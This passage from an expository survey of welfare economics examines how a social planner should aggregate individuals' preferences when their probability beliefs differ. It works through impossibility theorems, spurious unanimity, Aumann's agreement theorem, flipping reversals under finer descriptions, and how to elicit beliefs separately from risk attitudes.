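Copying one person's preferences violates the stricter principle. Suppose the planner copies Ann's. If Ann finds two prospects equally good and Bob prefers one of them, the principle requires the planner to share Bob's preference, but the planner is indifferent.

The condition that nobody's utility is a combination of other people's holds exactly when, for every person, there are two lotteries that this person ranks differently and everyone else finds equally good. It always holds if each person cares only about their own well-being level, as in the tables used so far. It can fail when people care about the same things.

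If everyone has the same utility function, the planner can adopt it and use a weighted average of their probabilities. In each state the weighted sum is then the common utility times a₁p₁(s) + … + aₙpₙ(s), which the planner can treat as the probability of that state. Mongin's example is an insurer consulting a panel of experts about a new policy. If the experts all want what the insurer wants and disagree only about the risks, the insurer can follow them whenever they all prefer the same option.

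A less obvious exception needs three people. Ann and Bob each care only about themselves, and their mother's utility is the sum of theirs. Ann's probability for state one is 0.8, Bob's is 0.7 and their mother's is 0.4. The planner gives Ann and the mother a weight of 1 each and Bob a weight of 2. In state one, Ann's utility has a total weight of 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, where the 0.4 comes through her mother, and Bob's has 2 × 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.8. In state two, the totals are 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 for Ann and 2 × 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.2 for Bob. The ratio between Ann and Bob is 2 to 3 in both states, so the planner ranks outcomes the same way in both and behaves as if state one had probability 0.6, even though all three people count and no two agree about the odds. With three or more states, this works only if the three sets of probabilities happen to lie on one line.

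### Theorems without outcomes

Broome's Probability Agreement Theorem is the counterpart in Jeffrey's decision theory. Besides the axioms and ex ante Pareto, it needs two assumptions to guarantee that the planner and every individual agree about probabilities. One is the implausible assumption about prospects such as nuclear war. The other is that everyone's utility is unbounded above and below. Broome needs the second because, in Jeffrey's theory, the same preferences usually fit many different pairs of probability and utility, and they determine the probabilities only when utility is unbounded in this way. Neither assumption is enough alone. Without them, the planner and the individuals need to agree only about propositions that everyone considers neither good nor bad news.

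Broome accepted these complications because the value of an outcome can depend on people's beliefs. Savage's own example of an outcome, a swim with friends, carries a risk of cramp, so its value depends on how likely people think a cramp is. An ex post planner avoids the theorems by applying the Pareto principle only to outcomes, which must have values that don't depend on anyone's beliefs. Jeffrey's theory has no such outcomes, so within it the planner can't avoid the theorems this way. Broome thought this objection to the ex post approach strong but not necessarily conclusive, since complete possible worlds might serve as outcomes. For a real planner, though, a "state" always leaves something unsettled, so some disagreement about the odds will remain within each cell of the table.

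Broome also stated, without proving it, that a planner's utility can be a sum of individual utilities only if the probabilities agree. Bradley (2003) showed in *Axiomatic Bayesian Utilitarianism* that identical probabilities are necessary and sufficient for such a sum in Jeffrey's framework. Agreement between the probabilities follows from a Pareto condition if the individual and social rankings are separable in a particular sense. Bradley (2005) returned to this connection in *Bayesian utilitarianism and probability homogeneity*.

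### People without exact probabilities

The theorems about expected utility assume that everyone has an exact probability for every state, but few people do. In 2016 Eric Danan and colleagues studied people who consider a whole range of probabilities and prefer one prospect to another only if it is better at every probability in the range. A planner can respect two people's beliefs if their ranges overlap. If Ann's range for state one is 0.4 to 0.6 and Bob's is 0.45 to 0.65, for example, the planner can use probabilities between 0.45 and 0.6. If the ranges don't overlap, the planner has to ignore one of them.

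Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that overlap is not enough once people find some probabilities more plausible than others. In this model, a person finds prospect f at least as good as prospect g if, for every probability distribution p,

Σₛ p(s) × u(f(s)) + c(p) ≥ Σₛ p(s) × u(g(s)).

The number c(p) is a margin of tolerance. It is 0 for the distributions that the person finds most plausible and larger for less plausible ones, so f may do somewhat worse than g under a far-fetched distribution without losing its place. Nakamura assumes that the planner's preferences have the same form and that for each person there are two outcomes between which only that person isn't indifferent. Ex ante Pareto then makes the planner's utility a weighted sum of individual utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and also requires

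c₀(p) ≥ αᵢ × cᵢ(p) for every person i and every distribution p,

where c₀ is the planner's margin and αᵢ is person i's weight. The planner must find some distribution most plausible, so c₀ is 0 somewhere. At that distribution, cᵢ must also be 0 for everyone with a positive weight. Unless there is a distribution that everyone finds most plausible, somebody's weight is 0.

Even a tiny disagreement in beliefs is enough to force the planner to ignore someone. Suppose Ann's margin is 100 × (p − 0.50)² and Bob's is 100 × (p − 0.51)², where p is the probability of state one. At p = 0.505 both margins are 0.0025, so each finds that value almost perfectly plausible. But no value makes both margins 0, and the planner has to ignore either Ann or Bob. This happens even though the model relaxes the usual standards of rationality by allowing the planner's preferences to be intransitive.

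Nakamura also derives the condition from a much weaker Pareto principle, which requires the planner to follow one person's preference only when everyone else finds the preferred prospect at least as good in every state. Nobody else's beliefs matter then, so the conflict cannot depend on spurious unanimity. Two private choices illustrate the conflict, with utility equal to well-being. Ann and Bob each choose between a sure 5 and a gamble that gives the chooser 10 in state one and 0 in state two. Ann's probability for state one is 0.8, so she values the gamble at 8 and takes it. Bob's is 0.2, so he values it at 2 and takes the sure 5. Neither choice affects the other person, so the principle requires the planner to follow both preferences. A planner with a single probability for state one cannot do so, because it would have to be above 0.5 to agree with Ann and below 0.5 to agree with Bob.

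### Letting the weights vary by state

A planner can keep ex ante Pareto by accepting that the ranking of outcomes will differ from state to state. The planner then ranks prospects by the weighted sum of expected utilities, in which the weights on individual utilities vary from state to state. Mongin shows that the conflict disappears if neither the individuals nor the planner has to value outcomes the same way in every state, and calls the solution mathematically trivial. In 2006 Christopher Chambers and Takashi Hayashi also dropped this requirement, within Savage's framework.

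The drawback is that the planner's beliefs can no longer be identified from its choices. In the bridge example, the planner gives the two groups weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in the state with traffic from the island, and 0.2 and 0.8 in the other. These weights fit a planner who thinks the states equally likely and gives the groups weights of 1.6 and 0.4 in the first state and 0.4 and 1.6 in the second. They fit equally well a planner who thinks the first state has probability 0.8 and uses weights of 1 and 0.25 in that state, and 1 and 4 in the second.

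Mongin tried to recover the beliefs with a method that the economists Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind had proposed. It uses the preferences a person would have if their probabilities were some given numbers. Those preferences reveal how much the person values each outcome in each state, and their actual preferences then reveal their actual probabilities. Once Mongin applied the Pareto principle to both sets of preferences, the impossibility returned for every group of states in which people's tastes are sufficiently diverse. Suppose one holidaymaker cares about the choice between climbing and canoeing, another cares about the choice between picnicking and swimming, and neither cares when the weather is bad. If good weather can be fair or excellent, the planner has to copy one person's relative odds of fair and excellent weather, but the planner's probability of bad weather is not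 constrained in this way.

Mongin and Pivato's Theorem 1 keeps some of the planner's beliefs by separating two sources of uncertainty. People disagree about one source, such as the direction of the traffic, and agree about the other, such as a coin toss. If s is the state of the disputed source and o that of the agreed one, the planner ranks prospects by

W(f) = Σᵢ Σₛ Σₒ q(o) × pᵢ(s) × uᵢ(wᵢ(s, o)).

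Everyone, including the planner, uses the probabilities q for the coin. The planner has no probabilities for the traffic and only records each person's beliefs about it. The theorem assumes that individuals maximise expected utility, that the planner obeys ex ante Pareto, and that the planner ranks the remaining prospects consistently once either source of uncertainty is settled. The result of the coin toss must not affect this ranking, but the direction of the traffic may. If the ranking must not depend on the traffic either, everyone has to hold the same beliefs about the traffic too.

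Under this rule, the planner favours whoever gave the highest probability to the state that comes about. Suppose there are 10 units to share between Ann and Bob in either state, and each person's utility is the logarithm of what they get. Ann gives state one a probability of 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.2. The planner's best division is 8 for Ann and 2 for Bob in state one, and the reverse in state two, so one of them always ends up with 2. Each expects a utility of about 1.80, the same as from a sure 6.06, so both prefer this to an equal division, which would give each of them 5. Together they value the arrangement like a sure 12.12 units, although there are only 10 to share.

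Mongin and Pivato give two arguments for favouring the better predictor. People who predicted correctly probably prepared better, and one might want to reward that. People might also endorse the weights themselves, because their probabilities express how much each state matters to them. On the other hand, poor predictors probably prepared badly and may need compensation. One might also object to both rewards and compensation, because a fair division shouldn't depend on whose beliefs turned out to be correct, which may be luck. Mongin and Pivato don't resolve this debate. The objection about luck seems the strongest in the example, where only their guesses distinguish Ann from Bob. The planner still builds the bridge, since any rule that satisfies ex ante Pareto must do so.

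### Whose belief a risk-sharing group adopts

Dividing the 10 units in this way amounts to a bet between Ann and Bob. Gollier (2003), in *Who should we believe?*, asks how a group whose members can make such bets should treat a risk they face together. The members have different beliefs and keep them after learning what the others think. In each state, the group divides what it has to maximise the sum of λᵢ × pᵢ(s) × uᵢ(cᵢ), where cᵢ is person i's consumption and λᵢ is a fixed weight.

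At the best division, an extra unit is worth the same to the group whoever receives it. Call this value ψ(s), so that λᵢ × pᵢ(s) × uᵢ′(cᵢ) = ψ(s) for everyone. Now compare two states that have the same total to share but slightly different probabilities. Taking logarithms and comparing the states gives

Δcᵢ = Tᵢ × (Δ ln pᵢ − Δ ln ψ), where Tᵢ = −uᵢ′(cᵢ) / uᵢ″(cᵢ).

Tᵢ is person i's absolute risk tolerance, which is high for someone whose utility curve is nearly straight. The total is the same in both states, so the changes in consumption add up to zero. Therefore

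Δ ln ψ = (T₁ × Δ ln p₁ + … + Tₙ × Δ ln pₙ) / (T₁ + … + Tₙ).

The percentage change in the group's probability is thus an average of the members' percentage changes, weighted by risk tolerance. If Ann's tolerance is 3 and Bob's is 1, and Ann thinks state two is 8 per cent more likely than state one while Bob thinks they are equally likely, the group should behave as if state two were about 6 per cent more likely. Someone with no tolerance for risk has no influence, because the others insure that person completely against the group's risks.

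The effect can be large. Suppose Ann's and Bob's tolerances are 3 and 1 at every level of consumption, and their probabilities for state one are 0.8 and 0.2, which are odds of 4 to 1 and 1 to 4. The group's odds are 4^(3/4) × (1/4)^(1/4) = 2, or 2 to 1, so the group acts as if state one had probability 2/3. With equal tolerances, it would use 1/2.

The rule for combining people's probabilities depends on how their risk tolerance changes with consumption. A group should use a geometric average if its members all have the same constant absolute risk aversion, but a weighted arithmetic average if they all have logarithmic utility. Gollier describes a couple who disagree more about earthquakes than about floods. Suppose both give a flood a 2 per cent chance, while one gives an earthquake a 4 per cent chance and the other 1 per cent. The geometric average is 2 per cent for both disasters. With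 logarithmic utility and equal weights, the couple should use 2 per cent for floods but 2.5 per cent for earthquakes when deciding how much to spend on prevention.

In most groups the collective probability also depends on wealth. Gollier considers two people with constant relative risk aversion of 1 and 2. When their weighted probabilities are equal, the less cautious person has half the total influence at an average consumption of 0.375, two-thirds at 1 and four-fifths at 3. So a planner for this group can't set probabilities before considering consumption. Influence is independent of wealth only if everyone's risk tolerance rises with consumption at the same constant rate, which may be zero.

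Gollier's result concerns efficiency, so it doesn't show that risk-tolerant people are better judges of the odds. It also treats bets based on conflicting beliefs as real gains, which critics of spurious unanimity dispute. And it applies only where the group can divide the gains and losses, as it can with money but not with the loss of an old way of life.

### Giving some weight to both approaches

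Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, weaken ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance together. Their planner has to follow unanimous preferences only if the planner also finds the favoured prospect's outcome at least as good in every state. With the other usual axioms for expected utility and some technical conditions, this leads to

W(f) = γ × Σᵢ αᵢUᵢ(f) + (1 − γ) × Σₛ π(s) × V(f(s)).

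Here γ lies between 0 and 1, and the weights αᵢ sum to 1. The first part is a weighted average of people's expected utilities, each calculated with that person's own beliefs, and the second is an ex post valuation calculated with the planner's belief. If γ is above 0, V must be the average of people's utilities with the same weights αᵢ. The planner is in effect one more member of society, whose beliefs get weight 1 − γ.

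Two examples show the effect of γ. In a duel, each gentleman gets 1 if he wins, −5 if he loses and 0 if there is no duel, and each thinks he has an 85 per cent chance of winning. Each expects 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1, so both want to fight, but their average payoff is −2 whoever wins. The planner forbids the duel if γ is below 20/21. In the second example, a father can pay for a three-year degree for each of his two children or for eight years of study for whichever does better in a test. Each child thinks their chance of doing better is one in three, so each expects 8/3 years from the competition and prefers the sure 3, although the competition gives an average of 4 years whoever wins. The father pays for the two shorter degrees if γ is above 3/4. If γ is between 3/4 and 20/21, the same rule forbids the duel and respects the children's wishes.

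This may match many people's intuitions about the two cases, but that is because the duellists expect to gain so little. With equal weights, the rule values the bridge at 3 × γ − 1.5 × (1 − γ), which is positive whenever γ is above 1/3. A planner who forbids the duel and respects the children would therefore build the bridge.

Ceron and Vergopoulos prove that, if people's tastes are sufficiently diverse, the compromise satisfies ex ante Pareto in full only if γ is 1, and statewise dominance in full only if γ is 0, unless the relevant people share a belief. A planner with γ at 0.2 rejects the bridge that everyone wants, and a planner with γ at 0.5 builds it even though it lowers the total in both states. The axioms don't determine which value of γ to choose.

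## Deciding whether the planner may override people's beliefs

A planner who turns down the bridge overrides a preference that everyone shares. According to the impossibility theorems, a planner with a consistent ranking of outcomes will sometimes have to do this when beliefs differ, unless the planner copies one person's preferences. But the theorems alone don't justify overriding people, because one could equally conclude from them that the planner should give up the consistent ranking.

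### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin argues that a bare preference doesn't give the planner a reason to act. If I prefer books to gymnastics, that doesn't show that society should spend more on libraries. He also thinks a planner who acts for other people shouldn't invent considerations that none of them has. The planner can therefore use only people's reasons for their preferences, which are probabilities and utilities if they maximise expected utility. The Islanders want the bridge because they expect traffic from the island, and the Mainlanders want it because they expect traffic from the mainland. These reasons conflict and the planner can't settle the conflict, so the planner has no duty either to build the bridge or to refuse it.

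Mongin assumes that people reflect carefully and satisfy Savage's axioms, so his argument doesn't depend on anyone being irrational. He also shows that such cases are common. If two people hold different probabilities and disagree about which of two outcomes is better, there are infinitely many pairs of prospects that they rank the same way for opposite reasons.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler made the same point in 2004 with the duel, in which either gentleman can back down beforehand. In *Agents in Discord*, Metschl describes each as 90 per cent sure that he will win. With the earlier payoffs of 1 for winning and −5 for losing, each expects 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and wants to fight. But a gentleman should want to fight only if his chance of winning is above 5/6, and their two chances must add up to 1, so no single probability could make the duel attractive to both. Gilboa and his co-authors conclude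 only that the agreement gives society no compelling reason to prefer the duel, which is weaker than saying that society should forbid it.

One argument for giving differences in belief less weight than differences in taste is that a trade based on different beliefs can please both people beforehand but only one afterwards. If Ann likes bananas, Bob likes apples, and they swap fruit, both are still glad of the swap after eating. If they bet on tomorrow's weather, both are glad of the bet today, but one will lose what the other wins. Broome gave a political version of the argument in 1990, saying that democratic principles may require social decisions to reflect what people want, but that requiring them to reflect what people believe is a very different matter.

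There are two difficulties with this. The first is that Mongin's argument applies to tastes as well. He imagines a bridge that is certain to end the old way of life and to make life more convenient for the poor. The cynics welcome the first consequence and dislike the second, while the sentimentalists feel the opposite. Suppose each group values the consequence it likes at 5 and the one it dislikes at −2. Both groups want the bridge, again for opposite reasons, and Mongin thinks the planner need not endorse this agreement either. If he is right, his argument also counts against the ex post planner, because ex post Pareto requires the planner to follow unanimous preferences about outcomes.

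But the cynics and the sentimentalists each gain 3 from their bridge, exactly as they expect, whereas with the original bridge one group loses 9 and the other gains only 6, whichever way the traffic runs. This suggests that the objection to the original bridge is about its results, and that conflicting reasons are only a warning sign.

The other difficulty is saying what makes a belief mistaken. A sunny day doesn't show that someone who gave rain a probability of 0.8 was wrong. If there is a correct probability of each gentleman winning, at least one of them is overconfident, but Broome doubts that one-off events always have a correct probability. Without one, the planner can point out only that no single probability fits both men's beliefs, and they never claimed to agree.

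### What people would want if they knew more

Fleurbaey argues that preferences formed in ignorance deserve less respect, and his argument doesn't require a correct probability. It builds on welfare economists' usual practice of giving informed preferences precedence over uninformed ones. Fleurbaey finds nearly the same point in a 1981 paper by the economist Peter Hammond, who warned that the Pareto principle is more demanding under risk and that misperceived probabilities undermine it.

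Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) develop the argument with a medical example in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* Two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa gives them one of two medicines. The first leaves both with a considerable visual impairment (utility 0.8). The second gives one child perfect sight (utility 1) and leaves the other with a severe impairment (utility 0.65). Each child has an even chance of perfect sight, so the second medicine gives each an expected utility of 0.825, and ex ante Pareto requires Teresa to choose it.

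Teresa cares about inequality as well as total well-being. She would choose the first medicine if she knew that the second would cure Adam and leave Bill severely impaired, or the reverse, even though the total would be 1.6 instead of 1.65. So she knows what she would choose if she knew which of them would be cured, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think rationality requires her to choose it now. They call this the Principle of Full Information. For a planner ranking prospects by their outcomes, it amounts to statewise dominance.

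Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that consent given in ignorance does little to justify a choice, even when the ignorance is unavoidable. They are answering the objection that a guardian acting only for Bill, with the same information as Teresa, would consent to the second medicine. They draw their conclusion from a variation in which Teresa knows that Bill will be the unlucky one, while his guardian still thinks the odds are even. The guardian consents, but Teresa can't justify her choice to Bill by citing that consent. Nor could she if she didn't know but could easily have found out.

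Everyone in this story agrees on the odds, so the argument weakens ex ante Pareto even when beliefs are the same. The argument also counts against the bridge, because a planner who adds up well-being would reject it after learning which way the traffic will run, whichever way that is.

The full-information argument doesn't apply when the planner's choice would depend on the information. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve note that it doesn't apply when only one person's interests are at stake, or when everyone does well or badly together. In the variant of the bridge where traffic from the island costs the Mainlanders only 2, the total is 4 in one state and −3 in the other, so an informed planner would build in one state and refuse in the other. The argument also doesn't apply to the equal-risk gamble between 10 and 0. Fleurbaey's planner, who gives the 10 a probability of 0.5, accepts the gamble, although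 Ann and Bob, who give it 0.3, both prefer a sure 4. An informed planner would want the gamble in state one and the sure 4 in state two. The argument can therefore justify overriding a unanimous preference, but not replacing people's probabilities with the planner's.

Fleurbaey also considers the objection that, if the world is truly indeterministic, people facing a risk are not ignorant of anything. He replies that most practical risks come from ignorance of the facts, and that in any case someone who knows the final state knows more than someone who doesn't. Teresa's reasoning holds either way, because even if pure chance selects the lucky child, she knows beforehand that she will find the result worse than equal impairment.

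### Paternalism and private choices

Savage's axioms require each person's preferences to be consistent, but they don't require different people to assign the same probabilities. A planner who overrides someone's belief therefore can't defend this by calling the person irrational, and is open to the charge of paternalism. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve avoid the issue because Teresa, the decision-maker in their example, is choosing for children. If she were choosing for adults, respect for their autonomy might give her a reason to do whatever gives each of them the highest expected utility.

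For private choices, the planner can give advice and leave the decision to the person concerned. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties because it judged that the expected harms modestly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman. Whatever it recommended, each woman could decide for herself, so one who thought her own risk was unusually high could still choose to have a mammogram.

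People can't each choose their own bridge, and Metschl points out that they might insist on their unanimous choice even after realising that it rests on radically different beliefs and values. Societies already override people's choices, but this doesn't answer Metschl's point, because a common practice may be unjustified. The economist Paul Samuelson observed in 1947 that the law doesn't let even sane adults eat and drink whatever they think best, or sell themselves to consume more now.

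Mongin's distinction between preferring and deciding gives a better reply to the charge of paternalism. If the people vote for the bridge, democratic principles may require the government to build it, because legitimate political decisions come from the people. He thinks spurious agreement is a problem for this idea, but not a serious enough one to call it into question. The planner can therefore judge the bridge a bad prospect without having the authority to stop it. The charge of paternalism applies less to making that judgement than to stopping the bridge.

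### When the planner knows better

A planner's probability may be no better than anyone else's, especially if the planner has the same evidence and merely interprets it differently. Mongin complains that the ex post school doesn't say how the planner should form a probability, beyond taking all relevant information into account.

Mongin gives an example, shown here with illustrative numbers, in which the planner does know better. An urn contains 90 black balls and 10 white ones. Ann and Bob each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Let E be the event that the number of white balls drawn is even, that is, zero or two. Someone who draws a black ball thinks that the other person probably did too, and gives E a probability of 0.9. Someone who draws a white ball gives E a probability of only 0.1. Suppose Ann and Bob each tell the planner, but not each other, that E has a probability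 of 0.1. The planner can infer that both drew white balls, so E is certain even though Ann and Bob both think it unlikely.

A planner who averaged their probabilities would get 0.1. Gilboa and colleagues' weaker unanimity principle also has a problem. It applies only to prospects whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on, which include a bet on E. If the bet pays 10 and utility equals well-being, Ann and Bob both find it exactly as good as a sure 1. The principle requires the planner to agree, although the bet is certain to pay 10. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises the same general objection, that the principle can force the planner to adopt preferences that everyone would abandon after pooling their private information.

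The example supports letting a planner override people's beliefs when the planner has information they lack. But the planner could also share that information. Once Ann and Bob hear each other's reports, they draw the same conclusion as the planner, who no longer needs to override their beliefs. This defence of overriding works best when there is no time to tell people what the planner knows, or when they wouldn't believe it.

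### Why Aumann's theorem doesn't settle disputes

If rational people always converged after exchanging opinions, the planner could wait for them to agree and use their shared beliefs. The economist Robert Aumann proved a theorem of this kind in 1976. It shows that two people must assign the same probability to an event if two conditions hold. They must have started with the same prior, meaning the probabilities they held before receiving any private information. Their current probabilities for the event must also be common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on.

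To prove this, let M be everything that is common knowledge between Ann and Bob. Ann's private information divides M into cases. Her probability for the event must be the same number, a, in every case, because otherwise it wouldn't be common knowledge. Under the shared prior, the probability of the event given M is an average of her probabilities across these cases, so it is also a. The same reasoning with Bob's information shows that this probability equals his number, b, so a = b.

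If the two gentlemen shared a prior, they could not both be 90 per cent sure of winning and know this about each other, because each would have to treat the other's confidence as evidence about his own chances. Harsanyi believed that rational people with the same information would hold the same beliefs, a view now known as the Harsanyi doctrine. Metschl adds that shared evidence should gradually remove any initial differences in belief.

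Real disputes don't have to meet these conditions. Savage's axioms don't imply that people share a prior, and people with different priors can know everything about each other's opinions and still disagree. Common knowledge is also hard to reach. One exchange of reports is enough in the urn example, but Mongin conjectures that for any fixed number of exchanges there is a case that needs more. Metschl observes that people often have to decide before the information that would settle the matter exists. For instance, shared evidence about the traffic arrives only after somebody has built the bridge.

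Even when the conditions hold, people can agree without having pooled what they know. Suppose Ann and Bob each toss a fair coin and look only at their own. Whatever they see, each gives a probability of 0.5 to the coins matching, and this is common knowledge. They agree, as the theorem requires, but if they told each other what they saw, they would know whether the coins match.

When people persistently disagree, the planner can infer that at least one of Aumann's conditions fails, but not who is wrong. If they disagree because their priors differ, more information may not settle the disagreement before the planner has to act.

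### No outcome is free of further uncertainty

The ex post planner proposes to override people's beliefs about states while respecting their preferences about outcomes. This requires outcomes whose value to people doesn't depend on their beliefs, and Broome's example of the swimmer who may get cramp suggests that there may not be any. The value of swimming depends on the swimmer's belief about getting cramp. The value of swimming and getting cramp also depends on a belief, because a swimmer with cramp may drown, and the same problem arises for each fuller description. The objection is that one can't draw a line between prospects and outcomes in principle, even if one can often draw a workable line in practice. Broome takes the objection seriously but leaves open whether an appropriate line exists. Mongin finds it a powerful objection that an ex post planner stops at an arbitrary point.

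Hild (2001), in *The Instability of Robust Aggregation*, describes the process as fractal-like because what counts as a utility at one level of detail is a mixture of beliefs and utilities at the next. His example is a board of directors considering a factory in Europe. They may begin with two outcomes, building it and not building it. They may then divide the first by whether the euro rises against the dollar, and again by how much.

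Dividing outcomes in this way can reverse an ex post planner's decision. Suppose the planner first treats the bridge as a single outcome. The Islanders and the Mainlanders each value it at 3, using their own beliefs about the traffic. The total is +6, and ex post Pareto itself requires the planner to build. If the planner then divides the outcome by the direction of the traffic, the total is −3 in both states and the planner must refuse, although nobody's beliefs or tastes have changed.

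A further division can reverse the decision again. Suppose traffic can be light or heavy, and each group expects that the traffic it welcomes will be light and the traffic it dreads will be heavy.

| Traffic mostly | Volume | Islanders' value | Mainlanders' value | Total | Islanders' probability for this volume | Mainlanders' probability for this volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the island | Light | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
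| From the island | Heavy | 18 | −12 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Towards the island | Light | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Towards the island | Heavy | −12 | 18 | 6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

These figures are consistent with the earlier ones. If traffic runs mostly from the island, for example, the Islanders expect 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 18 = 6 and the Mainlanders expect 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 12 = −9, as before. But the total is now +6 in every case, so the planner should build after all.

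Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (2003) call these reversals "flipping" in *Flipping and ex post aggregation*. In their chapter of the volume edited by Fleurbaey and colleagues, they state a theorem that such reversals can go on forever. For some probabilities and utilities, the group's preference keeps reversing as the description becomes finer, while every individual's preference stays the same. In their example, Alice and Bob must either both have dessert or both go without. Going without is worth 0 to each. The dessert isn't named on the menu.

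| Description | Alice's value | Bob's value | Total | Alice's probability, given dessert | Bob's probability, given dessert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dessert | 8 | 4 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Ice cream | −16 | 16 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Pie | 16 | −32 | −16 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Chocolate ice cream | 68 | −136 | −68 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Vanilla ice cream | −100 | 320 | 220 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

The group adds up its members' values and averages their probabilities. If they treat dessert as a single outcome, its value is 12, so they should have it. If they distinguish ice cream from pie, the average probability of each is 1/2 and dessert is worth (0 − 16) / 2 = −8, so they should not. If they also distinguish the two flavours, dessert is worth 5/16 × −68 + 3/16 × 220 − 1/2 × 16 = 12, so they should have it.

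Other ways of combining the numbers don't help much. In *Stable Aggregation of Preferences*, Hild finds that every ex post rule that satisfies the Pareto principle is unstable, meaning that its choices can reverse when the description becomes more detailed. If the group's choice between two options also depends only on people's views of those two, the reversals can continue without end. Hild's paper on robust aggregation reaches a similar result for Isaac Levi's compromise, under which a unanimous preference counts only if people would still hold it after adopting one another's probabilities.

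An ex ante planner doesn't have this problem. Each person's expected utility for the bridge stays at 3 however finely the planner describes it, so the total is always +6. But the total is stable because the planner accepts people's beliefs at every level, including the beliefs that make them agree for opposite reasons. Its stability therefore gives no reassurance to anyone who found that agreement unconvincing.

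### One probability inside each outcome

The ex post planner can stop the reversals by using one probability for everyone inside each outcome as well as between outcomes. Suppose the planner thinks that light and heavy traffic are equally likely in either direction. If traffic runs mostly from the island, the Islanders then get 10.5 on average and the Mainlanders −4.5, for a total of 6. The figures are reversed in the other state, and if the directions are equally likely too, the bridge as a whole is worth 3 to each group. The total is 6 at every level. In general, for any outcome that can turn out in several ways t,

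Σᵢ Σₜ π(t) × uᵢ(t) = Σₜ π(t) × Σᵢ uᵢ(t),

so it doesn't matter whether the planner adds across people before or after dividing the outcome.

The drawback is that the planner can no longer accept even people's own valuations of outcomes. The Mainlanders value traffic from the island at −9, but the planner has to enter −4.5. Ex post Pareto then concerns how well off the planner estimates people to be, rather than what they prefer. This suits Broome and Fleurbaey, whose numbers measure people's good or advantage, but not a planner who wanted to override beliefs while still respecting preferences about outcomes.

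Even if the planner uses a single probability, the level of detail can still matter when the planner dislikes inequality. Suppose the planner gives the worse-off person double weight, and a coin toss decides whether Ann or Bob gets a prize worth 4 while the other gets 0. Treated as a single outcome, the toss gives each person an average of 2, so the planner values it at 2. Divided into heads and tails, it gives one person 4 and the other 0 in each state, so the planner values it at 4/3. If the alternative is a sure 1.5 for both, the planner chooses the toss in the first case and the sure 1.5 in the second. Each further division can only lower this planner's valuation or leave it unchanged, so a choice between a gamble and a fixed sure alternative can change at most once.

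### Complete possible worlds as outcomes

Broome suggests treating complete possible worlds as outcomes, which would remove the source of the reversals. A complete world specifies everything anyone might care about, so nobody's valuation of it depends on probabilities. Hild and his co-authors agree that adding up utilities over such "ultimate states" would prevent the reversals. Fleurbaey in effect assumes such states when he requires each person's well-being level in a state to reflect all relevant information about how that person fares.

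This works as an answer to the claim that the distinction between prospects and outcomes is incoherent. The exception is Jeffrey's theory, where one can divide every proposition further and none describes a single world.

In practice no planner can list complete worlds, and Hild, Jeffrey and Risse think this makes ex post aggregation look like "a pipe dream". The reversals make the problem worse, because even a fairly detailed description may not give roughly the right answer. The bridge's score goes from +6 to −3 and back to +6 with successive divisions, and nothing guarantees that the next division will bring the planner any closer to the final answer.

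Still, the theorem shows only that people's beliefs and values can be arranged to produce endless reversals, not that they usually are. The reversals require people to keep disagreeing about what happens within each outcome. Once they agree about those probabilities, the equation above applies, and a planner who adds up utilities gets the same total however much more detail is added. Such a planner can therefore stop short of complete worlds, at a level of detail beyond which people agree about the odds. If residents disagree about how high a river will rise but agree about the damage at each height, the planner can use the heights as outcomes. It is much less clear where to stop with the bridge, because the two groups could disagree about the traffic, its effect on the old way of life, and whatever follows from that.

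## Separating people's beliefs from their risk attitudes

A planner who replaces people's beliefs but keeps their risk attitudes must estimate their probabilities and utilities separately. Mongin remarks that welfare economists rarely mention this requirement.

### One choice, many explanations

Suppose Carol finds a sure level of 49 exactly as good as a prospect that gives her 100 in state one and 16 in state two. If p is her probability for state one and u is her utility function, then p × u(100) + (1 − p) × u(16) = u(49), and therefore

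p = (u(49) − u(16)) / (u(100) − u(16)).

This equation has two unknowns, her belief p and her utility curve. With square-root utility, p is (7 − 4) / (10 − 4) = 0.5. If her utility equals well-being, p is 33/84, or about 0.393. Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 would fit some increasing utility curve.

Now suppose the planner thinks state one has probability 0.7 and substitutes that for Carol's belief.

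| Carol's utility | Her probability for state one | Certainty equivalent at her own probability | Certainty equivalent at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to well-being | 0.393 | 49 | 75 |
| Square root | 0.5 | 49 | 67 |
| Logarithm | 0.611 | 49 | 58 |

The planner should choose the prospect over a sure 70 if Carol is risk-neutral and pessimistic, but the sure 70 if she is cautious and thinks the odds are even. Had the sure amount been 49, Carol would have made the same choice in either case.

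### Asking about a fair coin

Savage's theorem implies that a full enough set of Carol's choices would separate her beliefs from her risk attitude. The quickest way to do this is to offer her the same stakes on an event whose odds everyone accepts.

1. Ask Carol whether she would rather win on heads or on tails. If she doesn't mind, her probability for heads is 0.5, whatever her curve looks like.

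2. Offer her 100 on heads and 16 on tails, and ask which sure level is just as good. The utility of that level must be halfway between u(16) and u(100). Carol will answer 49 if her utility is the square root of well-being, 58 if it equals well-being, and 40 if it is the logarithm.

3. Set u(16) to 0 and u(100) to 1, so that p = u(49). If she answered 49, then p is 0.5 and the planner can stop. If she answered 58, more coin tosses are needed to place 49 on the scale. A Carol whose utility equals well-being values a toss between 16 and 58 at 37, a toss between 37 and 58 at 47.5, and a toss between 47.5 and 58 at 52.75. These levels have utilities of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375, so p is between 0.375 and 0.4375. Further tosses bring it closer to 0.393.

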